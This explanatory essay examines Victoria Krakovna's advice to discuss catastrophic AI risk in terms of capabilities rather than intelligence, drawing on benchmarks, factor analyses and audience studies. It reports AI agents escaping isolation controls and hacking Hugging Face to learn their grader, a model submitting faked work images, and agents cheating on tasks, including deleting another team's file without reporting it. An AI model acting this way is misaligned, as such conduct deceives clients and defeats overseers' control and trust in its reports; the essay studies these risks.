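# Victoria Krakovna's advice to discuss AI risk in terms of capabilities, not intelligence

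## What the 2023 post recommends, and why

Discussions of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence mostly concern the possibility that humans lose control of highly capable AI systems, with disastrous results. People in these discussions have tended to use the vocabulary of intelligence. They ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which is roughly an AI system at least as able as humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. They also ask what would follow from superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On 11 August 2023, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, advised them to change the vocabulary. Her short post, "When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence", appeared on her blog and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where AI safety researchers publish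 and argue.

Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. According to Tufts University's notice for her talk *Paradigms of AI alignment*, many people know her best for a database of specification gaming, in which an AI system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Her more recent work, according to MATS's profile *Victoria Krakovna*, deals with deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers would not want, and with ways to keep such a model under control.

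In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10%. She said the main way this could happen is misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems gain power in pursuit of goals nobody meant them to have. She also called the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain, and said her view rests about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples. Because her case relies so heavily on argument, it depends a good deal on the terms used to make it.

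### The recommendation

Krakovna recommends saying "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence", and "super-competence" or "superhuman capabilities" instead of "superintelligence". A capability here is something an AI system can do, judged by its performance rather than by how it does it or whether it understands. She mainly has in mind general capabilities, which are useful across many tasks, such as long-term planning, modelling the world, scientific research, manipulation and deception. Developers could in principle produce these one at a time, but she expects them to arrive together because all of them probably increase with scale. Her recommendation therefore changes the central term in the argument about risk but keeps the argument general.

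Krakovna advises avoiding the word "intelligence" only when discussing catastrophic risk. She keeps it for research into what AI systems understand, and thinks it useful to ask how far researchers have got in capturing particular aspects of intelligence or giving a system real understanding of the world. She drops it for catastrophic risk because a system could cause a catastrophe without having any of those properties. Her evidence that talking about capabilities instead helps is her own experience of conversations in which people talk past each other, and she cites no survey or experiment.

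### Two definitions of general AI

To show that the worry was about capabilities all along, Krakovna points to two definitions of general AI that people working on the risk commonly use. One is PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), a term Karnofsky (2021) coined in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, whether as a single system or as a collection of them. The definition specifies the work the AI can do and doesn't require it to have an inner life. It also doesn't specify how large the speed-up has to be, which matters a lot for judging how dangerous the AI would be.

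Karnofsky introduced the term PASTA partly to shed "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI, which is much the same motive as Krakovna's. But she lists PASTA as a definition of general AI, though he thought it might be narrower than AGI and that something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

The other definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists, looked for what they had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

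$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, done and received so far and gives the probability of each next action. An environment, $\mu$, returns an observation and a reward after each action. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, so it measures how well the agent achieves that environment's goal. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the sum of its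 weighted scores over all environments in $E$.

The measure weights the environments because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does very well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the rest. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward would score higher.

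Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no algorithm computes $K$ for every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supported the measure's focus on performance but rejected its appeal to Occam's razor. These problems don't affect the plain-English sentence, which is all that Krakovna uses.

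She quotes that sentence, however, without its first two words, "Intelligence measures". Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence, and their definition is very close to what Krakovna calls general capability. They considered the philosopher John Searle's objection that a system could behave intelligently while understanding nothing, and replied that understanding matters only if it affects measurable performance. They gave the same answer about consciousness and emotion. Krakovna objects to the word "intelligence" because of how other people interpret it, and has no objection to this technical concept.

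### What listeners hear

Krakovna thinks people often hear "intelligence" as a claim about something human. They connect it with being conscious, being alive or having emotions, none of which an AI system needs to be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a driverless car. If one hits you, it makes no difference whether the car has subjective experiences. The logic is hard to fault. Whether a different noun prevents the mistake is an empirical question, and some experiments have now tested anthropomorphic wording (wording that attributes human traits to a machine). Krakovna's own list of capabilities also includes "deception" and "manipulation", which suggest a mind with intentions at least as strongly as "intelligence" does, so a speaker who follows the advice may replace one human-sounding word with two others.

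Krakovna next mentions the word's associations with harmful beliefs and ideologies, without giving details. Critics of the concept have described these associations at length. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces how people have used claims about mental ability to justify ranking one another. Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 to show that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life. According to Cave, the word "intelligence" was fairly marginal in English until about this time, and came into wide use along with eugenic ideas.

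The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern-style intelligence test in 1905 to find children who needed special education. American psychologists used it to rank everybody. Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford-Binet version in 1916, predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". The US Army tested 1.75 million people during the First World War, and Carl Brigham used recruits' results in a 1923 book to rank races, with "Nordic" people at the top. He later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

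Cave takes no side on the science of general intelligence, and he calls the idea of abandoning the word "quixotic". Aristotle held that those with superior reason are natural masters and those without it natural slaves, and European colonial powers later used the argument. Cave suggests that people in a culture that has absorbed this idea will expect cleverer machines to enslave them, which would explain the fear of superintelligence whether or not it is justified. Replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities", as Krakovna advises, helps here because an argument about what systems can do, and what they could do to us, does not need the premise that more intelligent beings are natural rulers.

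Talking about capabilities does not make the discussion value-free, though. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They cite disability advocates who object that standard tests ignore how disabled people perform in a wider social setting. But they also find value judgements in definitions based on capabilities. OpenAI defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly define it by capabilities instead of processes, and leave out physical tasks, which is also a choice about what matters. Using the word "capabilities" therefore avoids the history of IQ testing, but people still have to choose which abilities should count. That choice is at least easier to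 defend for catastrophic risk, where the relevant abilities are those that could let a system escape human control.

Probably the best of Krakovna's reasons concerns moving goalposts. When an AI system does something impressive, she observes, people often reply that it lacks "true intelligence" or "real understanding". Her example is the "stochastic parrots" argument. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described a language model as stringing together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. They were also warning about dangers, such as bias, so their argument is not in itself a reason not to worry. The goalposts have moved before. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that people regarded feats of memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence until machines made them trivial, and that chess had turned out to be largely a matter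 of brute-force search.

Much of this is irrelevant to assessing risk. Krakovna recounted in a later post that in July 2026, about a thousand of OpenAI's internal AI agents coordinated on an improvised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the grader in their evaluation worked. The agents got in whether or not they understood what they were doing.

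Still, some sceptics use "no real understanding" in a practical sense, to mean that the system will fail once conditions change. Legg and Hutter give the example that Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable player if someone altered the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened. Discussing capabilities turns this objection into a prediction about performance that people can test, though it does not refute it.

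Krakovna's point about mathematics and politics is weaker. She thinks people are more likely to connect "intelligence" with being very good at maths than with being very good at politics, although political skill may be closer to what would let a system overpower humans. The contents of intelligence tests fit this. The Wechsler scale for adults includes arithmetic, vocabulary, short-term memory and picture completion, and the psychologist Ian Deary, whom Cave quotes, says that intelligence tests do not measure social adroitness, leadership or charisma. But the contents of tests don't show how people use the word in ordinary speech. People do call a shrewd negotiator intelligent, and Krakovna offers no data on how often. "Capable" doesn't bring a politician to mind either, unless the speaker also mentions manipulation. Speakers can do that while still talking about intelligence, as the Future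 of Life Institute did when it warned about AI "out-manipulating human leaders".

Finally, she finds "intelligence" too abstract. It can become a mythical ideal that no actual AI system could meet, whereas "competence" makes it easier to be specific about the level of ability. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has similar doubts about the classic arguments for AI risk. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he complains that most of them often rely on fuzzy concepts such as general intelligence and on toy thought experiments. But "general capabilities" can be just as fuzzy, and Legg and Hutter's definition, which Krakovna adopts, is itself very abstract. The advantage of "capabilities" is partly grammatical, since it is more natural to ask "capable of what?" than "intelligent at what?" "Competence" also has a drawback, because in everyday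 English a competent surgeon or pianist is often merely an adequate one.

### Earlier calls for better terms

The Future of Life Institute's article on AI myths, which is older than Krakovna's post, already states that the real worry "isn't malevolence, but competence". A few paragraphs later, though, it returns to the language of intelligence, describing the main concern as being with "intelligence itself" and explaining human control over tigers by the fact that "we are smarter".

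*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) went further, taking up a proposal by the researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger to talk about "prepotent" AI. Deploying such AI would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. A system could be prepotent without being superintelligent. Critch and Krueger named technological autonomy, speed of replication and social acumen as abilities that might be enough, and they preferred to start from such specific sets of capabilities. They also avoided "superintelligence" because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about it seemed to them to assume that AI systems behave roughly like rational agents.

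Critch and Krueger proposed a new technical term with a two-part definition, which suits a research report better than a conversation with a sceptical colleague. Krakovna proposes a smaller change. She keeps the general argument that they wanted to move away from, but replaces "intelligence" with "capabilities", a word everybody already knows.

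## Restating the case for AI risk in terms of capabilities

Krakovna applies her advice to what she calls the basic argument for catastrophic risk. Its two premises are that the world is on track to develop generally capable AI in the next few decades, and that such AI is likely to outcompete or overpower humans. To restate a premise her way, a speaker replaces "intelligent" with "able to", says what the system is supposed to be able to do, and asks what evidence would bear on that claim.

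| | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence" wording | AI will match human intelligence within a few decades. | More intelligent beings dominate less intelligent ones, so a superintelligence would dominate humans. |
| "Capabilities" wording | Within a few decades, developers will build AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. | AI that plans, does research and manipulates people better than humans can is likely to outcompete or overpower them. |
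| Evidence for | AI completes a growing share of varied, realistic work under constant test conditions. | AI gets its way against people who are trying to stop it, for example by breaking into defended networks. |
| Evidence against | Progress stalls, or stays confined to tasks that developers specifically trained for. | People keep control of systems that outperform them, even when the systems' goals conflict with theirs. |

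The "intelligence" versions may well be true, but they are hard to check because two people can agree about everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

### An example with numbers

The claim that "AI is nearing human intelligence" can be restated as a claim about paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave real freelance projects to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The index is the share of projects on which human judges find the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Judges compare each submission with the professional's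 version and ask whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or 6 of 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, which would be 99 projects on the full set. The restated claim is that the share of these freelance projects that the best agent could complete to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Anyone who doubts this can dispute the choice of projects or the judging without first defining intelligence.

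The new claim is also much narrower than the old one. Fable 5.2 still failed on 59% of the projects, which are digital jobs with a written brief. None of the fields 新智元 lists tests manipulation or political skill. Completing 16 times as many projects also doesn't make an agent 16 times as capable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small change in a benchmark score can correspond to a huge change in ability, or the reverse.

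The test conditions also changed. Fable 5, an earlier model, scored 16.1% in July 2026 using new software in which a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. So part of the rise since 2025 probably comes from better software around the model and a larger budget. The 16.1% score covers only the 218 projects evaluated before US export controls interrupted the work, and counting the other 22 as failures would lower it to 14.6%.

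Models did less well on a different test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

Krakovna supported the first premise with the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and with scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as developers increase computing power, data and model size. That evidence was current in August 2023. The trend she expected continued, and a speaker making the argument now should use recent figures, because a listener can reasonably ask what has happened since GPT-4.

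### What it takes to have a capability

"Capability", like "intelligence", needs a definition. If an agent does better once a second agent checks its work, for example, it isn't obvious whether the model has become more capable. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

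Their full definition has two parts. First, the model must succeed reliably across a range of test cases under some set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt. Second, a case counts only if the model's output is best explained as being directed at the task. This is what they mean by "trying", and they take no position on whether models are really agents.

Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but this isn't evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking how the answer responds to changes in the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". A model that is only following the instruction fails the first check because it still answers 57.

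High scores can overstate a capability. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of causal reasoning which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised one of the test datasets. This complicates the idea that only performance matters, because the reason a model performed well matters too.

Low scores can also mislead, which is a more serious problem for safety. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, and Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that there be some suitable conditions under which it succeeds. To show that a model can't do something dangerous, an evaluator would have to rule out success under every such set of conditions, including ones nobody has thought of. A test in which the model rarely "tries" gives little evidence about whether it has the capability.

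As for the agent with a built-in critic, Harding and Sharadin usually count prompts and surrounding software as background conditions, but they think it makes sense to call the result a new model when the software chains model calls together in complex ways. Risk assessments should evaluate whatever people will deploy.

### Does capability explain dominance?

Krakovna supports the second premise with a historical example, that humans have driven other species extinct. She says some animals may be more "intelligent" than humans in certain ways, but humans had more general capabilities, such as language and the ability to develop technology, which let them control their environment.

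This argument risks being circular. If "more generally capable" means better at getting one's way in all sorts of situations, including against opposition, then more capable entities dominate by definition, and one couldn't apply the premise to an AI until one knew whether it had dominated. Krakovna's explanation of human dominance mostly avoids this problem, because one can tell whether a species has language and technology without knowing whether it came to dominate. She claims that these abilities caused human dominance, which is plausible and not true by definition.

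The argument from human history still rests on one case. Large populations also developed human technology over many generations, and a single person without inherited tools or knowledge would be in serious danger from a lion. The closest parallel in AI would be many copies of a system sharing what they learn. It's less clear what the history implies about one capable system that people run and supervise. General capability also doesn't decide every contest. Humans have never eradicated rats, and the people with the broadest abilities don't usually end up in charge of everyone else.

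Humans have also caused many extinctions unintentionally, for example by clearing land for farming. A stronger party can wipe out a weaker one without being hostile to it, but only if the stronger party wants something that conflicts with the weaker one's survival. For AI, the usual reason to expect such a conflict is instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. An AI system built to cure a disease and one built to maximise profit would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off.

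When she presents this thesis to machine learning researchers, Krakovna cites mathematical results on power-seeking. Some of these results concern optimal policies, which earn an agent the most reward possible. After one researcher objected to how she had summarised their work in a talk, she apologised and suggested saying that many decision-making algorithms have power-seeking tendencies. Results about optimal behaviour are relevant, but they don't establish that a system trained in practice will behave that way.

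Around January 2024, Krakovna remarked that the best language models seemed "surprisingly non-consequentialist" for their level of capability, meaning that they showed less sign than she expected of choosing actions for their results. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 fit that description poorly.

### "Why build it, then?"

One reader of the 2023 post commented on a drawback of the new wording, which is that if deception is presented as one capability among others, people will ask why anybody would create AI that is good at it. The reader thought that open-ended ways of creating capabilities might produce deception by accident, because of instrumental convergence, and that "intelligence" becomes the better word at this point.

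Krakovna agreed that people might assume capabilities are uncorrelated and that developers can leave out the dangerous ones. She thought this assumption was fairly easy to answer, because deception arises as a side effect of building language models that are useful to people and good at modelling the world. Her example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A later example comes from the Remote Labor Index. 新智元 reports that in one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the finished model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. A client who looked only at the images might have paid for the work.

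She added that people who think developers can avoid building deceptive systems, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, often reject instrumental convergence too, so the word "intelligence" probably wouldn't persuade them either. That is fair about LeCun, but it does little to answer the objection, which was about listeners who are puzzled and have never heard of instrumental convergence.

Another reader gave that person a simpler answer, which was that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is highly capable at everything, and have been getting closer faster than almost anyone expected. This answer doesn't depend on a theory of how abilities are connected. But it leaves open whether a company could aim for high capability at nearly everything while training its systems to be bad at deceiving people.

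One reader proposed varying the phrasing, using "intelligence" and "capabilities" alongside terms such as "cognitive ability" and "general problem-solving ability". Someone who finds a claim convincing in one version and baffling in another may notice that they hadn't understood it. The reader particularly wanted to keep "cognitive ability" because it hints at why the various capabilities tend to go together. The term also excludes capabilities such as the strength of a robotic arm, which have little to do with the argument.

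This is a weakness in Krakovna's wording, and saying "cognitive capabilities" once or twice would mostly fix it. But IQ tests are supposed to measure "cognitive ability", so the phrase brings back some of the associations she wanted to avoid. Varying the terms suits a conversation better than a technical document, where readers tend to assume that a new term means a new thing.

### Whether abilities rise together

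Krakovna's answer to the objection depends on her claim that general capabilities develop together. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence about this, most of it from factor analysis, a statistical method psychologists developed to study human test scores. Researchers can apply it to a table of scores with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on all the others, a single number for each model is enough to reproduce most of the table.

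Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, collected public leaderboard scores for 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and ran the main analysis on the 96 configurations that had all 12 scores. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and one factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar result across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75% of the total variance.

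Some of this is because models have improved over time. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations even if the abilities are only weakly related. When Zhu removed the trend with release date, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate the change precisely, and the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

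Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found signs that different abilities are becoming less correlated across models. On a set of four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. However, the later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

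A strong general factor doesn't show that there is one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, separate abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI also found a second, weaker pattern that is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Claude models tended to be good at agentic tasks and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

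Why a developer would build an AI that can deceive people depends on whether its abilities are separate or all come from one underlying ability. If they all come from one, the developer can't leave out deception without holding back the rest. If they are separate, leaving it out is at least conceivable, although skill at deception probably overlaps with skills customers want, such as writing persuasively and working out what other people believe.

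In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues defined 18 capabilities in advance, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences, and had GPT-4o rate how much of each a test question demands. They used the ratings to build a predictor of which questions each of 15 models would get right. They tested it on kinds of task that it had not seen. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor ranked the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

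The ADeLe Team, which conducted the study, argues that factor analysis can easily miss abilities. The method detects only differences between models, so it misses any ability that all of them have or that none of them has. This helps explain why one earlier analysis found three factors in language models and another found one. The study's 15 models all date from early 2025 or before, so the study is better evidence about how to measure capabilities than about what AI can do now.

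Krakovna was right that AI abilities have tended to rise together, but nobody has settled why, and there is little evidence on whether this holds for the abilities that worry her most. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, retrieving information from long texts, following instructions and professional work, but none measures deception. In the same remarks from around January 2024, Krakovna judged that deception and manipulation seemed to be "lagging a bit behind" the abilities that make models useful for alignment research, such as writing tests and critiques. She warned that this could change. Correlated abilities can still arrive at different times, and the order matters a lot if people hope to use AI to make later AI safe.

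### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Krakovna's second premise is that capable AI is *likely* to overpower humans. Evidence about capabilities can show only that it could. Whether it is likely to also depends on propensity, which is how likely a system is to do something it is able to do. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, capability concerns whether a model succeeds when it "tries", and propensity is roughly how often it "tries".

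Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

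OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the ability to do harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated company network. The designers had deliberately built no route for an attacker into the network, but the model broke in anyway. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do. Although cheating on a task is different from attacking a network, a list of this model's capabilities would give a poor idea of how it usually behaves.

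A low rate is only partly reassuring. It was measured in Gray Swan's scenarios and counts only the cheating that Gray Swan detected, so it could be too low for a model skilled enough to hide its cheating. Companies also run agents in enormous numbers. If the 0.8% rate carried over to ordinary use, the agent would cheat in 8,000 of every million runs.

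## What audience research says about the wording

Krakovna's evidence that the change of wording helps is her own experience of conversations. A direct test on an audience would be simple to design. Researchers would write two versions of a short text arguing that AI poses a catastrophic risk, identical except that one uses "intelligence" wherever the other uses "capabilities". They would give each reader one version at random, then ask what the text claimed and whether it was convincing. The first question matters more because Krakovna worries that people hear "intelligence" as a claim about consciousness or emotion. If researchers asked only whether readers agreed, they would count the text as a success even with someone who finished it convinced that AI is dangerous because it will come to hate people.

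Searches found no experiment of this kind, and running one would be difficult. "Superintelligence" has no equally familiar counterpart, so a version with "super-competence" would test an odd word as well as a different idea. The effect of changing one noun would also probably be small. By the usual rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,600 readers for each version, and none of the most closely related studies had that many participants in total.

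Changing a single term could affect how people see AI. Researchers have called software that makes or supports decisions, such as whom to hire, an algorithm, a computer program, a robot or artificial intelligence. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) suggests that an "automated system" may sound less advanced than "artificial intelligence", which people associate with more potential. If Krakovna's substitution works the same way, dropping "intelligence" could prevent some misunderstandings but also make the systems sound less powerful than she thinks they are.

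### The closest experiment

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the broader idea that language that makes AI sound human misleads people. They edited published articles about large language models and recommendation systems (software that suggests what to watch or buy) into two versions with the same content. Recommendation systems are "smart engines" that make predictions in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions in the other. A remark that nobody fully understands how language models "think" became one that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

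Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one version. The final sample was 815 people in the United States, of whom 718 read one of these versions. The other 97 read excerpts from articles warning of catastrophic risks, which let Hou and colleagues check whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind.

They analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the wording has an effect and that it has none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which can only fail to find an effect, it can provide evidence that there is none. The 13 outcomes ranged from who is to blame when AI causes harm to whether humans might lose control of it. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will become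 as good as human teachers.

The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, gave weak support for an effect on the one about teachers, and was inconclusive on five, including loss of control. The reassuring combined result on loss of control therefore probably depends a good deal on the results for recommendation systems, which few people would expect to take over.

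People who read the warnings came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this was overwhelming. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text says may matter more than its style. But even the warnings produced no clear change in views about loss of control, so that question may be poor at picking up subtle effects. The questions on loss of control and on testing also differed before and after reading, which makes a change within one group hard to interpret. Comparisons between the two wordings avoid this problem because both groups answered the same questions.

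For Krakovna's purposes, the main gap is that none of the study's 13 outcomes measured whether participants thought the systems were conscious, alive or emotional. The edited texts were neutral explainers, so they contained no argument about risk that a reader could misunderstand. The study also didn't test the word "intelligence", and "AI" appears in both versions of the passage about language models.

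Even so, replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" in a single conversation is unlikely to have much effect on how worried people are, though it might help them understand what the speaker means. Hou and colleagues changed far more than one noun, over several pages, and saw little immediate effect on opinions. Repeated exposure over months or years could affect opinions more, but a one-session experiment can't measure that.

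### Named risks and real events

Some of the dangers that surveys ask about have "intelligence" in their names. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 people in the United States that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Superintelligence came 13th, while AI used for scams or to manipulate individuals came 2nd, behind misinformation.

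The "manipulation" and "superintelligence" items describe different things, so the greater concern about manipulation may not be due to the wording. The manipulation item covers scams such as faked voices and phishing emails, which people already encounter and for which other people are responsible. The superintelligence item describes an AI that surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation. Its definition calls this a "hypothetical scenario", which could lower concern whatever noun is used. It also refers to "cognitive abilities", so the item already contains some of the language Krakovna prefers.

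The 7th item, "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", is a closer comparison because it is about humans losing control and doesn't mention intelligence. It ranked six places above the superintelligence item, but the gap could easily be chance. Travis M. warns against reading much into the order of items whose confidence intervals overlap, and only the top three stood clearly above the bottom twelve. Gradually handing over decisions is also a different danger from a system that takes control. On average, participants were at least "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence and every other item except AI suffering.

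The survey also included an experiment in which about half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the rest saw a longer description with examples as well. For superintelligence, the longer text described an AI that was a better mathematician, psychologist and investor than any human, which is roughly how Krakovna would want a speaker to explain it. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because this average includes unrelated concerns such as deepfakes and AI romance, it doesn't show whether describing the AI's abilities raised the rating for superintelligence.

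The market research firm Engagious got a much stronger response to its script about catastrophic AI risks after adding a real event. It tested the script in two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first version argued that people should worry about these risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

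The agents had to get around the controls isolating them from the internet before they could reach Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days that three outside investigators spent at OpenAI, describes a hack that lasted several days.

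Most of the focus group participants had not heard that OpenAI said one of its AI models had gone rogue and hacked a startup. The German broadcaster DW had reported it on 22 July, six days before the first groups met (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Many participants were horrified to learn of it, and Engagious found that catastrophic risks they might have dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

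Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't give the number of participants. The second script also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, so the break-in may not be the only reason it did better. Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for regulation, and it reported participants' reactions without publishing scores for each part of the script.

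If the effect is real, it fits the survey. The long description of superintelligence asked people to imagine a billion AIs working together, while the focus groups heard about something that had happened. Travis M. thought concern might rise if people learned that a hypothetical danger had become real. But the effect doesn't favour either wording, since a speaker who prefers "intelligence" can use the same example.

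### Persuading people and getting them to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked what would move people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (here, mainly human extinction). Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

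Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst overall. It ranked last or second-to-last in most population groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This method measures only relative strength, because one message has to come last even if they all work. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond relative strength when they conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

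They attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth, and difficulty relating to dangers nobody has experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. If the explanation is right, changing "superintelligence" to "superhuman capabilities" wouldn't help much, because the message would still be about everybody dying in an unfamiliar way. A message's theme mattered more than its presentation, which agrees with Hou and colleagues' findings on substance and style.

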